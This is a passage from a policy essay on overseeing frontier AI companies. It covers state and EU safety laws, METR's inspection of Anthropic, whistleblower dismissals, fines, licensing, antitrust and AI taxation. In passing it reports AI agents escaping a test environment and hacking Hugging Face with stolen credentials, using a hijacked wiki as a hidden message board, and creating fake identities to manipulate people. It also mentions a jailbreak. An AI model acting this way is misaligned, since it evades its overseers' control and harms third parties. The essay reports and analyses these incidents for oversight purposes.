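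Other companies have loosened their rules too. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Two months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main safety framework, and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

Some revision is sensible, because the companies wrote their first rules before they knew much about testing these models, and a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the people the rules were meant to restrain decided on the changes, and outsiders could only complain. In Pettit's terms, the rules were ideals the companies had adopted rather than limits on them.

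OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since begun running frontier training without a live internet connection, and a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

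These measures are substantial, and a company that cared only about speed would hardly have lost eleven days to them. But they gave outsiders only the first part of accountability, and only as much of it as OpenAI chose. The company decided when to stop and when it was safe to restart. Employees might be able to tell the public more, but OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sensitive information, which may make others cautious.

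### A limit that companies would agree among themselves

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

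This would address the problem of stopping alone if the developers could measure ability in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum perplexity that no model could go below without approval.

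Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to manipulate. One model could be far better at hacking than another that predicts text equally well, because its developer had given it more reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would push every company towards that kind of training, so models could become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed at the agreed level.

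A better measure would help outsiders as well as the companies, since anyone could compare a published figure with a published limit. Outsiders would still need a way to check the figure. The companies would be answering only to each other if they set the limits, judged one another's safeguards and chose the penalty for breaking the agreement.

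## Public oversight by disclosure, inspection and sanction

Even if AI companies agreed on limits among themselves, someone outside the industry would have to check whether they kept to them. A public body can hold a company to account only if it learns what the company is doing, can verify the facts, is free to reach its own judgement and has the power to act on it.

A weakness at any of these points weakens the whole process. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a regulator hears about 80% of serious problems, confirms 70% of those, judges 90% of the confirmed cases fairly and can force a remedy in 60% of those it judges fairly. It would remedy about 30% of serious problems (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6). Hearing about every problem would raise that only to 38%, while being able to force a remedy every time would raise it to 50%. A regulator with no power to act achieves nothing, however much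 it knows, unless publicity shames the company into changing.

### What companies must disclose

Most AI safety law so far is about disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

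These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send risk summaries to the state for models they use only internally.

SB 53 also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. That partly turns their voluntary safety rules into what Pettit would call limits. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

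New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that one amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Providers have until August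 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but did not propose changing the timetable for general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
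| Models with the strictest duties | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
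| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation. This approach makes sense when legislators don't yet know which risks are serious or which safeguards work. But it depends on companies reporting the right events to people who can use the information.

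Before passing SB 53, California legislators narrowed its reporting duties so that some kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Because nobody was hurt, a developer could argue that it need not report such an escape unless the agents had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Airlines and pilots learn a great deal from reports of near misses, and AI regulators will learn less if AI companies can keep their near misses private.

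Disclosure can also come too late. In September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. Techdirt, a technology blog, reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months earlier.

A threshold based on training computation may also miss powerful models as training methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25. The later model's developer would escape the reporting duties for it in California and New York, and the model would only just exceed the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

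Even a prompt and complete report may never reach the public. *SB 53* exempts incident reports, companies' assessments of internal risks and employees' reports from California's public records law. Some secrecy is necessary because a description of how an AI system broke into a server could help criminals repeat the attack. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year. The summary may show how often incidents happen, but not which company was to blame. Voters therefore have to trust officials to read the reports and act on them.

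### METR's inspection of Anthropic

A company's own report is more useful if someone can check it. The EU can examine a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. Neither American law requires an outside audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that earlier drafts of the RAISE Act required one, but the final version left it out.

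The best recent example of an inspection was voluntary. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with staff and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks.

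METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Its main published calculation used a score that combines many benchmarks and gave 1.9. Other analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

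From these numbers alone, a reader could argue that Anthropic had barely accelerated or that it was moving almost three times as fast. METR was more confident than the numbers alone would justify because it had seen other evidence. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its inspectors found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

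Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, because a public guide to automating AI research could intensify the race that worries METR. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since the information is valuable to competitors. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

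The inspection still revealed information the public would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and considering it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

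Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's inspectors agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed that threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, though the timing alone can't prove it.

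### What bank and nuclear inspectors can do that METR can't

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic compares this kind of access with bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

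According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave six researchers company laptops and office space. It can't veto what they publish, and it can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' design. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those of the November assessment, which let it redact anything that wasn't already public.

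METR differs from a bank supervisor mainly in its lack of legal authority, rather than in its secrecy. American bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but they work for the government, a bank can't refuse them access, and their agencies can order it to change. During METR's assessment, Anthropic could decline requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

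The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty, and the plant stayed closed for two years. If METR found something equally alarming at an AI company, it could publish a warning. The embarrassment would count as a consequence in Bovens's terms, but METR couldn't make the company stop.

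In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. He points to METR's small staff, its acceptance of free AI use and its social and financial links with people close to Anthropic. He also argues that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

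Gyges wrote before the November assessment, which contradicted parts of Anthropic's public account. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the idea that METR's ties to Anthropic determine its findings. His point about authority is stronger, because evaluators depend on the company they criticise for access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

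A legislature could fill some of this gap without publishing Anthropic's secrets. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A committee could read the full report in private, question Anthropic's staff under oath and judge whether the redactions were justified. The public would still have to trust the committee, but voters could remove its members.

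Inspection also carries risks. Techdirt reports that during security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. An inspector that tests dangerous abilities needs safeguards and may need to be inspected itself.

### Employees who report problems

Inspectors often find problems because an employee tells them where to look. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can do this.

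OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it had fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. It described a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no more specific explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

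Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, because an employee can break a rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's internal safety bodies and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If the warning is accurate, the dismissals could reduce what inspectors learn, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

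SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But it protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, so talking to METR doesn't qualify. The law would therefore do little for someone in the position Korbak describes, though other employment laws might help.

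The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

One good reason not to protect every disclosure is that an employee with a grudge could leak a dangerous technique and call it a warning. Lawmakers could instead let employees speak freely to approved outside inspectors who have a duty to protect secrets. A harder problem will arise if AI does most of a company's research, because fewer people will see anything worth reporting and whistleblower laws protect only people.

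### Fines and lawsuits

Fines are the main sanction in the American laws. They can punish a breach without taking a useful product away from customers, but they may cost a company less than obeying the law.

Suppose a company could earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early without the required safety report, and the state had a one-in-five chance of catching it. A $1 million fine would cost the company $200,000 on average. To remove the expected profit, the fine would have to be at least $500 million. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis, and the final figure is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Neither fine would deter this company. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. But a company might obey the American laws anyway to protect its reputation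 or avoid stricter laws later.

Liability lets people sue for compensation when they are harmed. Its supporters argue that it gives companies a reason to prevent risks that no regulator foresaw, because the companies know their own products best. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the RAISE Act gives the public no right to sue. People may still be able to sue under ordinary laws on negligence or defective products. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability will expressly cover software, including AI, so people injured by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless.

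Lawsuits work best when someone can identify both the injury and its cause. They would do much less about an AI company that gradually gained political influence, since no single voter could show a personal loss. They are also a weaker deterrent against very large disasters. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it before going bankrupt, so it would be too willing to take the risk. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge careless companies more, but they would struggle to price disasters that have never happened.

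### Licences, stop orders and bans

A licence would require a developer to satisfy a regulator before it trained or used a powerful model, just as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. The regulator could withdraw the licence if the developer broke its conditions. Licensing could be much more effective than a fine after an irreversible accident.

The objection that licences protect existing companies is especially serious here, because that protection could worsen the concentration of power that oversight is meant to control. When Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable models, critics suspected him of trying to keep competitors out. A regulator could reduce this danger by publishing its tests, charging small developers less and licensing only highly capable models. It would also have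 to cover models that companies use internally, because otherwise a company could do its riskiest work without a licence.

An order to stop is a more limited power, because a company needs no permission until a regulator finds a problem. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In 2018, the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing, after a scandal over accounts that customers had not asked for, and did not lift the limit until 2025. The bank could keep serving its customers, but it had a strong reason to reform. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a company's largest training runs while leaving its existing products on sale.

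Stopping a model would be much more disruptive once many people use it. The more hospitals and businesses depend on it, the more they will press the regulator to leave it alone. A regulator is therefore more likely to stop a model if it can act before release.

Some legislators want to prohibit the most powerful systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It hasn't become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

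The case for a ban is that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, and a clear prohibition leaves companies less room to negotiate than a licence does. Elected representatives, rather than company executives, would also decide whether to lift the ban. The main practical difficulty is deciding what to prohibit, because a narrow definition might be easy to avoid and a broad one could outlaw useful medical or scientific research. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Sanders' bill would cover systems already in use.

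A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless other governments agreed to similar limits. Enforcing the ban might require close surveillance of data centres, which would give the new department considerable power. These problems make a lasting worldwide ban difficult, but they are weaker objections to a temporary pause at a few companies that inspectors already know how to find.

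### Are legislatures too slow?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law will take effect about 18 months later. If AI is improving twice as fast as before, it will advance as much in those 18 months as it would have in three years at the old pace. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models more than five years later.

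Legislatures can respond faster if they set the aims and leave technical details to an agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act. The department could change a reporting form in weeks without a new law. A 2024 Supreme Court decision ended American courts' deference to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so Congress would have to state plainly what it was delegating.

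Governments lack expertise partly by choice. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise members on science from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority closed it to save money. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can employ people who understand frontier models. Keeping them may be harder, because AI companies can pay far more.

### Will regulators serve the industry?

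Regulatory capture happens when a public agency comes to serve the industry it was set up to oversee. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. A captured agency can also mislead the public, since people may trust a product more once officials have approved it.

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection. The agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the delay. The inspectors had legal powers and access to the plant, but the agency gave the company's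 interests too much weight.

AI regulators would be particularly exposed to this pressure because they would need information that only a few companies have, and many of their staff might hope to work for those companies. New York will charge large developers to fund its new office. This spares taxpayers the expense but could make the office cautious if companies can influence its budget. A fixed charge that companies can't renegotiate would be safer, as would a waiting period before inspectors could take industry jobs.

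Oversight can also be weak without capture. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people often diagnose capture on thin evidence and that governments can limit it without abandoning regulation. Having several overseers would help limit capture, because a company would have to win over all of them. Publishing an inspector's advice when the head of the agency rejects it would also help.

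### Does oversight give the executive too much power?

A president who could license AI companies, inspect their secrets and close them down could use those powers against critics. Controls meant to prevent an oligarchy of company owners could then help create an oligarchy of officials. The Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic had already given people reason to worry about this, and another case arose in June 2026.

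The Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both models. Techdirt reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. A day later, Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) used officials' comments to Axios to argue that the real motive was an old political grudge.

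Techdirt is openly hostile to the decision, and a jailbreak of a model with strong hacking abilities is a legitimate security concern. Officials could have had both motives. But American export control law exempts most such decisions from the usual court procedure for challenging an agency, so a company may struggle to make the government prove its case. The power to stop a dangerous model is much easier to defend if a judge can examine how officials used it.

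A legislature could divide the powers in the following way.

| Power | Who would hold it | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The legislature | Elections and constitutional review by courts |
| Inspecting companies | An independent agency whose heads serve fixed terms | It could not impose long bans by itself |
| Stopping a model in an emergency | The same agency | The order would expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it |
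| Imposing large fines or long bans | A court | The company could appeal |
| Examining secret evidence | A legislative committee with members from rival parties | Members of either party could question officials |
| Enforcing the rules if the national agency fails to | State attorneys general | They would have to prove their case in court |

Dividing power in this way makes abuse harder but can also block justified action. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency and a court would each approve 20% of abusive orders and reject 20% of justified ones. If an order needs approval from both and they decide independently, only 4% of abusive orders succeed, but only 64% of justified ones do. The 14-day order in the table is a compromise that would let the agency stop a dangerous system at once on its own, without making the company wait years for a court to correct a mistake.

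Fixed terms do little to protect the agency's independence if a president can replace its leaders at will. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific reasons, and the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case. Congress could respond by leaving investigations to the agency and giving courts the final decision on severe sanctions.

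States add protection because their officials don't answer to the president. California's voters elect the attorney general who enforces SB 53, and New York's financial regulator answers to the governor. States can still cooperate with the federal government. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. That would reduce duplicate paperwork and let the state keep its own powers, unless Congress overrides them.

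State laws do much less to restrain the federal government's own use of AI. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists an exemption for risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If a president used AI to watch citizens or replace officials within the law, California would have little power to intervene under SB 53. Congress would have to change the law, or a federal court would have to rule the president's actions unconstitutional.

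## Competition law, public ownership, taxation and citizens' assemblies

Regulation can limit what AI companies do, but it leaves the same people owning and running them. Other measures would change who holds power. A government could break up the companies, build its own AI, take a share of the companies' profits, or give ordinary citizens a say in decisions about them.

### What competition law was for

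American competition law began as a defence against private power. Senator John Sherman, the main author of the 1890 act that the government later used against Standard Oil, said that people who wouldn't endure a king in politics shouldn't endure one over "the production, transportation, and sale" of life's necessities. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists and lawyers of the Chicago School persuaded American officials and judges to ask the narrower question of whether a company's conduct harms consumers, usually by raising prices.

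Carvalho thinks the narrower question is good enough when no merger could threaten democracy. The 2020 merger of the mobile networks Sprint and T-Mobile might have raised phone bills, but it could hardly have given anyone control of a large part of the economy. An AI company could gain much more power while charging very little.

The price test does protect companies from arbitrary treatment, because officials can check a forecast about prices against evidence. A government that could break up any company it thought too powerful might first target companies that had criticized it.

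Carvalho wants regulators who review mergers to measure how much of the whole economy one person or company controls. An investor at the top of a pyramid of shareholdings could buy companies in different industries without changing any industry's HHI score, which measures concentration only within that industry. To measure this wider control, regulators would have to trace who controls whom and which companies the others can't do without.

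They would also have to look beyond formal mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and reportedly paid it about $650 million, largely to license its models. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger but let it go ahead, because Inflection was not a strong competitor. In 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not count as a merger it could investigate.

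A stronger remedy is to forbid one company from owning two related businesses. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, since a railway that owned a coal mine could treat rival mines badly. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1909 that railways could still own shares in mining companies, which defeated much of the law's purpose. An equivalent law for AI would separate cloud computing from model development. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent computers to AI developers while building their own models, and in a chip shortage they could serve themselves first. To avoid the same loophole, the law would have to cover cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

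Separation also has drawbacks. Google pays for AI research from its advertising profits and designs its chips and models together. An independent model company would have to find other investors and, as a customer, might still be just as dependent on a cloud company.

Governments can instead make a dominant company deal with its rivals. In 1956 the telephone monopoly AT&T settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T could still shut competitors out of its own industry. A duty to license AI models might similarly achieve little if the owner still controlled the computers or the customers.

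Antitrust lawsuits are slow. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, almost five years after the government had sued. He refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google in the meantime. Merger reviews suit a fast-moving industry better because they take place before a deal closes.

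Competition would not make employers need workers again, and Jackson and Kanik's model implies that ending an AI monopoly would displace workers faster. There would be more wealth to share, but it would still have to be distributed.

### Public computers, public models and nationalisation

Public computing capacity gives researchers and small companies an alternative to renting from cloud providers. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol with 5,448 advanced AI chips. By then Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 at a single site in Memphis. Isambard-AI can support a lot of university research, including tests of companies' models, but it is too small to compete in training frontier models.

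Governments can also fund models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with documented training data, in September 2025. It was well behind the best commercial models. Even a weaker public model can still be useful, because suppliers can't overcharge customers as easily if those customers could run it themselves.

Carvalho recommends that democracies outside the United States develop AI systems they own and control. He compares this with Britain and France building their own nuclear weapons for independence and bargaining power within an alliance. He thinks the United States would benefit too, because allies with hollowed-out economies might move closer to China, and an alliance that relied on one country's data centres would be easier to attack. But Gefion, the Danish supercomputer he gives as an example, runs on chips from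 the American company Nvidia, so although Denmark can decide how to use it, the US government could still restrict the supply of new chips.

Nationalising the leading AI companies would go furthest. It could end the race between them and remove their founders' power. Legislators could question the people in charge, and voters could remove the government that appointed them. The US Congress did something similar with nuclear technology in 1946, when it gave a civilian commission a near-monopoly, and it did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.

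The main danger is that the strongest AI would then belong to the same government that commands the army and police. A president would no longer need a chief executive's cooperation, and employees who objected could not leave for an equally advanced competitor. The nuclear commission also had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which is partly why Congress abolished it in 1974. A government that owned an AI company might be just as reluctant to find fault with it.

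### What happens when income moves from wages to capital

Governments could tax the gains from AI without changing who owns it. Present tax systems are poorly designed for this because they tax work more heavily than capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculate that in 2023 EU governments taxed income from employment at 37.0% and income from capital at only 19.6%. Employees received 51.9% of all income. The table applies these rates to every €100 of income and leaves out taxes on spending.

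| Employees' share of income | Tax on wages | Tax on capital | Total | Capital tax rate that would restore the original total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.9% | €19.20 | €9.43 | €28.63 | 19.6% |
| 41.9% | €15.50 | €11.39 | €26.89 | 22.6% |
| 20% | €7.40 | €15.68 | €23.08 | 26.5% |
| 0% | €0 | €19.60 | €19.60 | 28.6% |

When ten percentage points of national income move from wages to capital, the government loses €1.74 in tax for every €100 of that income. The economy would have to grow by 6.5% to make up the loss. Yet even if wages disappeared, a 28.6% tax on capital income would keep revenue the same, and workers already pay a higher rate than that. The obstacle is mostly political. Owners of capital can move much of it abroad, and they may have more influence over tax law once other people have less.

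Growth doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people want better public services as they grow richer. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, automation increases output by 12%, but the EU's budget deficit still rises by almost 1% of the economy if services keep up with demand. If governments hold services at their present level, the deficit falls by 1.5%. But if foreigners own the additional machines, the deficit rises even with services held at that level, because much of the profit leaves the country. This supports Carvalho's warning about countries without AI companies of their own. The model covers only modest automation and assumes that nobody loses their job for good, so it can't show what would happen if AI did most of the work.

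### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend relying mainly on taxes on spending while AI replaces workers. A steady 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, because €100 buys only €80 worth of goods either way. Owners of AI companies can't avoid the spending tax by taking their income as profit, and it doesn't discourage investment. It takes a larger share of a poor person's income than of a rich person's, so Korinek and Lockwood combine it with an equal cash payment to everyone.

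Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing robots or computing power for now, because businesses would invest less in them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics also consider robot taxes hard to define and administer. A government that wants to tax AI services should tax only what consumers buy, as with value-added tax. Korinek and Lockwood do favour heavy taxes on "rents", which are profits beyond what was needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits. In practice, monopoly profits are hard to tell from a fair reward for taking a big risk.

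Taxes on spending could fail later if, as Korinek and Lockwood imagine, AGI systems do most of the work and use much of the output themselves, so that little of it reaches human buyers. They would then tax the AGI systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest calculation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also predicts that spending taxes will work during the transition but perhaps not after it.

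Carvalho describes how rich families could cause the same problem. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and its shopping. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and kept its house, the government would have very few transactions to tax.

A tax on spending is also a weak defence against oligarchy. A founder who spends little of a $100 billion fortune pays little tax and keeps the power that comes with owning a company. Korinek and Lockwood chose the tax to raise money efficiently, not to limit anyone's power.

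### Alaska, Norway and a public stake in AI companies

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would earn most when those companies did well, which is also when revenue from wage taxes might be falling. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood recommend building up such funds early. Alaska and Norway have the best-known public investment funds, both paid for with oil revenue.

Alaska created its fund in 1976 and has paid every eligible resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Residents who depended on the money would have needed political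 power to keep it.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025. The government normally spends only the expected return, about 3% a year, and the fund can't hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. These limits help it act as an ordinary investor, but it would still lose a lot of money if technology companies did badly. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions during a review of its rules, partly because the government feared the fund might have to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

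Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake in June 2026. According to his Senate office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), his bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. It would also require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them. A yearly payment of 5% of the fund would give each American slightly more than $1,000. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the tax would apply to any company once its AI sales reached $200 million a year. This threshold could lead a growing start-up to keep its sales just below it or sell itself to a larger company.

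AI companies have suggested milder versions. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes Sam Altman's plan for leading companies to hand over 5% of their equity. At the valuations Sanders used, a 5% stake would pay about $100 a person. Sanders had already dismissed the idea of giving up 5% of profits as an attempt to "buy off the public".

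The larger stake appears to be popular. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69% supported moving half of the companies' stock to a public fund. Critics object on several grounds:

- Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Oil stays in the ground until somebody extracts it, but engineers and investors can leave. Sanders replies that AI is also a shared resource because companies built it from humanity's collective knowledge.
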